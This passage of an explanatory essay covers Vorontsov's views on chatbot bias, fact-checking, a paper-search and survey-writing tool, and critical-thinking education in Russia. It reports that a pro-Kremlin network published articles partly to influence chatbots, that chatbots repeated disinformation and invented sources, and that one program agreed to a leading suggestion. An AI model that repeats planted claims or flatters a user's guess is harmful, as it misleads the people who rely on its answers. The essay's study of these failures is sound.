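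The journalist also cites *More human than human* by Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023). They asked ChatGPT 60 political questions, both without a role and in the role of a supporter of particular parties, and repeated each question 100 times because the answers vary. The answers without a role were closer to those it gave as a supporter of the left, meaning the Democrats in the United States and the Labour Party in Britain.

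This method compares ChatGPT with its own imitation of a Democrat, which may be a caricature. People also rarely give chatbots questionnaires, and a model whose questionnaire answers lean left might still explain a tax dispute fairly. In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) later compared ChatGPT with the average American and still found a mismatch in values. This partly answers the objection about caricature, but it does not show that ChatGPT's answers were wrong, because the average American can also be wrong.

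Other evidence supports Vorontsov's worry that models will not give the full range of opinions. According to *DeepTRACE* (2025), between 55 and 95 per cent of answers from AI research agents were one-sided, depending on the product.

A program has to find all sides of an issue before it can show them. The model that Vorontsov published in 2020 with Feldman and Sadekova could help, since it treats an opinion as a recurring combination of words, semantic roles and sentiment. But it finds opinions that recur, whether or not they are reasonable, and repetition is easy to manufacture. Danshyna (2025), in *Don't ask ChatGPT*, reported a NewsGuard audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated claims from a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda in 33 per cent of cases. The network had published 3.6 million articles in a year, partly to influence chatbots. A program that looks for recurring combinations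 could easily classify this output as a widespread opinion.

Presenting both sides can also make a false claim seem more credible. Makhortykh and colleagues asked Bing Chat, Perplexity and Google's Bard 28 questions about Russian disinformation on the war in Ukraine, four times each. Between 27 and 44 per cent of the answers did not fully match what three experts had defined as correct. When an answer mentioned the Russian view, Bard left it uncorrected in 7.5 per cent of cases, Bing Chat in 35 and Perplexity in 40. In one session Bard rejected the claim that Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas, but in another it treated the claim as a realistic possibility.

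The audit covered only questions in English and the chatbots of 2023. Some of its standards are open to dispute, such as the range for Russian deaths, which relied on Western media and Ukrainian officials. Its most useful finding for Vorontsov's scheme is that outlets with direct ties to the Kremlin supplied less than 1 per cent of Perplexity's references. The researchers suggest that chatbots may have picked up false claims from outlets such as Reuters, which had reported them in order to refute them. An answer that repeats such a claim could mislead even if it contains an exact quotation and a working link to a credible source.

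Vorontsov's demand for fact-checking answers much of this objection, provided that facts are checked before opposing views are balanced. Whether Ukraine made up the Bucha massacre is a question of fact, and a chatbot should say plainly that Ukraine did not. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about what peace terms Ukraine should accept, and on that question a chatbot should set out the main positions. If it has to mention a position that depends on a false claim, it can correct the claim in the same place.

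In *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, Asmolov (2026) defends a similar approach, in which AI shows how different groups interpret an event without treating all claims as equally valid. Asmolov thinks authoritarian governments would find this harder to exploit than a program that only labels claims true or false.

A fact-check is only as reliable as the evidence it uses. Asmolov describes how state-backed Russian projects such as War on Fakes already use the language of fact-checking to endorse official claims. A model that consulted only such sources about Bucha would find plenty of support for the wrong answer. National AI systems could also reach incompatible conclusions about the same event.

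Not everyone in Russia wants chatbots to present several views. In May 2024 The Moscow Times reported on a discussion of digital rights where a speaker said of history that even with a teenager "you can't give them many points of view". The same month Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" for dodging political questions. A chatbot that followed Vorontsov's rule would not dodge political questions, but it would offer the many points of view the speaker objected to.

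## What he wants for Russian science and education

Vorontsov has proposed a tool for scientists that searches and suggests but leaves the writing to them. He presented it on 21 February 2024 at the Trapeznikov Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, in a talk called *Мастерская знаний* ("Knowledge Workshop"). He took the idea from H. G. Wells, who wrote in 1940 that the world probably had enough knowledge to solve its difficulties, but that it lay scattered and unorganised. Wells wanted "a sort of mental clearing house for the mind", which Vorontsov thinks is possible with current technology.

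The user gives the workshop a collection of papers as a search query, and it looks for documents on the same topics. The user adds the useful ones to the collection, which changes the next search. An ordinary search engine needs a few well-chosen words, which a newcomer to a field may not know. The workshop would also track new papers and trends, suggest a reading order and help map the ideas. Another kind of map could arrange papers by date, difficulty, number of citations or even "hype". Colleagues could build and discuss a collection together.

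### Writing a survey phrase by phrase

Vorontsov calls his method of writing surveys "machine aided human summarization". Suppose a researcher has collected forty papers on detecting fake news. The system first proposes an order in which the survey should cite them, and the researcher changes it. For each paper in turn, the researcher then clicks one of several buttons, which Vorontsov calls prompters, after the person who whispers forgotten lines to actors. The buttons cover the paper's main idea, method, merit, weakness, result and conclusion, and how other authors usually cite it. The system shows a ranked list of phrases, and the researcher picks one, edits it to fit the survey and goes on to the next.

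Vorontsov credits work by Andrei Vlasov from 2020 and Svetlana Kryzhanovskaya from 2022, so the method began before ChatGPT. He presents it as a way to write surveys, and its connection with verifiability is an inference from how it works. A prompter selects phrases from existing papers, and each phrase stays an exact quotation until the researcher edits it, so the prompter cannot invent a paper or a result as a chatbot that writes a finished review may.

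Other errors remain. If all forty papers come from supporters of one approach, the survey will be well sourced but one-sided. A phrase can also mislead out of context. For example, "the program detects 97 per cent of fakes" may describe an older system that the paper goes on to criticise. When the button for weaknesses draws on the paper's own text, it can find only the weaknesses that the authors admitted. The button for other authors' citations may fill that gap, but it may also repeat a misreading that many of them have copied from one another.

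The method is also slow. At three phrases per paper and two minutes per phrase, forty papers take four hours, not counting the reading needed to see whether each phrase is in context. A chatbot produces a review in minutes, but if the review makes 120 claims, checking them against their sources at two minutes each also takes four hours. Checking therefore removes much of the chatbot's speed advantage. The workshop can't force anyone to be careful either, since a tired researcher can click on the first phrase every time.

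### How well the search works

Vorontsov's talk includes an experiment that he and Ianina described in 2019 in *Regularized Multimodal Hierarchical Topic Model for Document-by-Document Exploratory Search*. Their program uses a topic model to estimate how much of each topic a page contains, then looks for documents with a similar mixture, because a search for documents that contain every word on the page would probably find nothing. It compares broad topics first, discards the documents that don't match, and moves on to narrower topics.

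The researchers compiled 100 queries, most about a page long, for each of two collections by copying passages from other websites. Three assessors worked on each query. They first looked for relevant documents with any tools they liked, including Google and Yandex, and then judged the documents the program had found. People took about half an hour per query, and the program took less than a second. On average, the program's precision, the share of its results that were relevant, was 7 per cent higher than theirs. Its recall, the share of all relevant documents it found, was 10 per cent higher.

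This is a good result for a program that replaces half an hour of searching, but it was tested on technology news rather than scientific papers. The collections held about 175,000 Russian articles from Habrahabr and 759,000 English ones from TechCrunch. Missing one article matters less to someone reading about a new phone than to a scientist, who may need the one paper that refutes the others. Recall is also hard to measure at this scale, because nobody can read 759,000 articles. The researchers counted a document as relevant only if an assessor or the program had found it, so documents that both missed did not lower either score.

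A separate system deals with science, covering papers from eLibrary, a Russian online library of scientific publications, and Wikipedia articles in 100 languages. Vorontsov reported a search accuracy of 94 per cent. The same model assigned documents to the headings of four subject classifications with an accuracy of 70 to 86 per cent, and his team shrank the model from 128 to 4.8 gigabytes. He does not define a correct search result in his slides, so the 94 per cent cannot be compared with the figures for technology news.

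To find trends, the program updates a topic model with each new 30-day batch of papers. Gerasimenko, Chernyavsky and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental learning of topic models for finding trend topics in scientific publications*, define a trend as a topic with a stable core vocabulary and a sharp, often exponential, rise in the number of papers. Vorontsov, a co-author, said in 2024 that the method detected more than 60 per cent of 87 trends in data science within a year of their appearance. That figure does not account for false alarms, which matter as much here as in fact-checking. Gerasimenko and colleagues have published a set of 91 trends that others can use to test their own methods.

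A trend also measures attention, which is a poor guide to truth. One example in the 2022 paper is "fake news detection", the field whose fifty-fold growth had impressed Vorontsov. That growth shows how many people took up the problem, but it is weak evidence of whether their programs work.

At the time of the talk, the workshop was a prototype called SciSearch.ai. Later work on its search function is the easiest to trace. Gerasimenko, Vatolin and colleagues (2024), again with Vorontsov, described a language model for scientific texts in *SciRus*. According to Moscow State University, staff of the laboratory of machine learning and semantic analysis trained a small version, SciRus-tiny, with eLibrary's support and released it openly. Vatolin reports in a dissertation on these models that eLibrary has put it into use, and the laboratory's later *sci-rus-tiny4* handles Russian, English and Chinese.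 These models turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They don't write sentences, so they cannot make up a reference, but they can still rank a bad paper first.

### Courses in information hygiene

Vorontsov regards appeals to think critically as empty words, so he wants people to practise. He told Scientific Russia that courses open to everyone should cover information hygiene, cognitive biases, propaganda, manipulation, the history of science and how delusions spread. Students would learn by analysing cases, starting at school. He said researchers have catalogued hundreds of biases, which can make people misread even true information if it is fragmentary.

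Cases suit the problem he describes. A student who is told that people are easily fooled can assume this means other people, but will find that harder to believe after falling for a false story in class.

A trial of such a course would have to measure how many true stories students reject, as well as how many false ones. Suppose that before the course they believe 90 of 100 true stories and 50 of 100 false ones, and afterwards they believe 60 of the true and 20 of the false. They now reject 30 more false stories but also 30 more true ones, so the course has made them more suspicious without making them much better at telling the two apart.

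Vorontsov's historical argument for education is weaker. He says that rationality and an open mind come naturally from good schooling, provided that people are motivated to seek the truth, and that there were enough such people in the Soviet era. In the same answer he complains that propaganda reversed the country's attitudes within a few years in the 1990s. But the adults of the 1990s had gone to Soviet schools, so if he is right about the propaganda, their education did not protect them from it.

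Choosing examples would also be a problem. A Russian teacher who used an official claim about the war in Ukraine as an example of manipulation could face prosecution under the law of March 2022. Foreign propaganda is a much safer subject. A course limited to it could still teach useful techniques, but students would get no practice on the claims they hear most often. Teachers would also need to agree on a definition, since Vorontsov uses "propaganda" as a neutral word for spreading ideas.

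### What developers and scientists owe the public

Vorontsov told Scientific Russia that developers should put "a positive value system" into what they make. He says they should ask whether they merely want to earn money or want to make the world safer, smarter and more convenient, and he admits that these aims sometimes conflict. He blames gloomy predictions about AI on an attitude he sums up as "I did it because I can", which he would replace with the aim of preserving and developing civilisation. He thinks scientists also have a duty to develop remedies for the risks of technology and explain those risks clearly. He says every technology should come with a guide to its safe use, though nobody has yet identified all the risks.

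Good intentions are a weak safeguard, because nearly everyone claims them. An engineer who builds a system for silencing critics of the state may sincerely believe that it preserves civilisation. The safety guide is the better proposal, because other people can test its claims. For example, a guide to the trend detector would give its rate of false alarms. A guide to a chatbot would report how often it guesses, and on which subjects. Outside testers already publish this figure for many models.

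### How Russian scientists use AI

Russian scientists have meanwhile turned to general chatbots for much of what the workshop was meant to do. Streltsova, Yudin and colleagues (2026) of HSE University interviewed 30 leading researchers between June and October 2025 for *ИИ в российской науке* ("AI in Russian science"). They invited nearly 400, chosen for their publication records, and many who declined said they had no experience with AI or did not feel expert enough. The interviews therefore show what some prominent scientists do and think, but not how common those practices and views are.

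The interviewees used AI to find and summarise papers, draft routine passages, polish their English and write code. A chemist said that searching for new information now took 15 to 30 minutes instead of a working day. All 30 also described limitations. The programs gave wrong formulas and cited sources that did not exist, and many of the scientists spent a lot of time rechecking the results. Some found it easier to do the work from scratch. A mathematician who had admired a program's derivation tested it on an example with four numbers and got a wrong answer. When asked whether a multiplication or division was missing, the program replied that one was.

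These scientists were judging the models of 2025 or earlier, but the mathematician's habit of trying a small example is useful with any model, though it depends on knowing the subject. Several interviewees feared that younger people would lose the ability to think critically, and a medical researcher complained of a master's student who could no longer write connected prose and made ChatGPT-style lists even in a notebook. Yet a senior biologist said that graduate students and undergraduates now did the AI work. Students in such a group are also the least prepared to catch a chatbot's mistakes.

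Streltsova and colleagues also give official statistics for 2024. About 6.1 per cent of Russian research organisations and 14.8 per cent of universities used AI, compared with 40.3 per cent of research organisations in the European Union. These figures are for organisations, so they may not include an institute whose scientists use ChatGPT on their own laptops.

The interviewees thought that banning AI in research and making scientists use it were both pointless, and wanted the scientific community to work out its own norms. But some asked for clearer rules on which confidential documents they may upload, and for courses on AI in master's and doctoral programmes. Nearly all of them had taught themselves. One said that hardly anybody attended the courses their university already offered. Vorontsov's courses could also be poorly attended if they were voluntary, which is a reason to put them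 in the school timetable, as he suggests.

### What universities ask of students

Russian educators broadly share his worry. The philosopher Vladislav Lektorsky, a member of the Academy, warned in www1.ru's *Schoolchild asked AI* (2026) that pupils who go to chatbots for ready-made answers may get used to not analysing information themselves. The title of a conversation between Kazakova and Kuzminov (2025) calls for "a culture of critical attitude" to AI's answers. In October 2026 Viktor Sadovnichy, the rector of Moscow State University, said that neural networks cannot develop critical and creative thinking and that universities should treat AI only as a way to make teaching more effective (Infox.ru, 2026). Vorontsov would presumably ask what exercises should accompany such statements.

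Some universities have focused on assessment. Daria Kozlova of ITMO, a university in St Petersburg, would let students use AI for practice but have only people evaluate the results. According to ITMO, she has also said that students need to know how to verify AI output. HSE University's *A Trap for the Advanced Student* describes an online exam, designed by Andrei Ternikov, that makes it much harder to get correct answers from a chatbot. Igor Remorenko, the rector of Moscow City University, relies more on teachers, and says in *MCU Rector on how AI Is changing students' academic life* that a supervisor will notice if a student simply copies AI-generated text. That may be true of clumsy copying, but it doesn't protect against a well-written paragraph containing a false claim.

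In August 2026 there was a proposal at Moscow State University to label coursework written with AI, according to a headline from the state broadcaster's news site Vesti (2026). The examiner would learn from a label how the student produced the text, but not whether the student had checked it. A student who had to hand in the source for each important claim would get some of the practice Vorontsov wants.

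In late October Sadovnichy also ordered the creation of a council to coordinate the university's work on AI. Vesti reported on 18 November that the council will propose priorities for research and teaching, coordinate work with outside clients and prepare recommendations on the legal, ethical and reputational aspects of the university's AI projects. Those recommendations could include the kind of safety guide Vorontsov has called for, but the announcement mentions neither a guide nor Vorontsov. The council's chair, Katerina Tikhonova, directs the institute where he had his laboratory in 2024.
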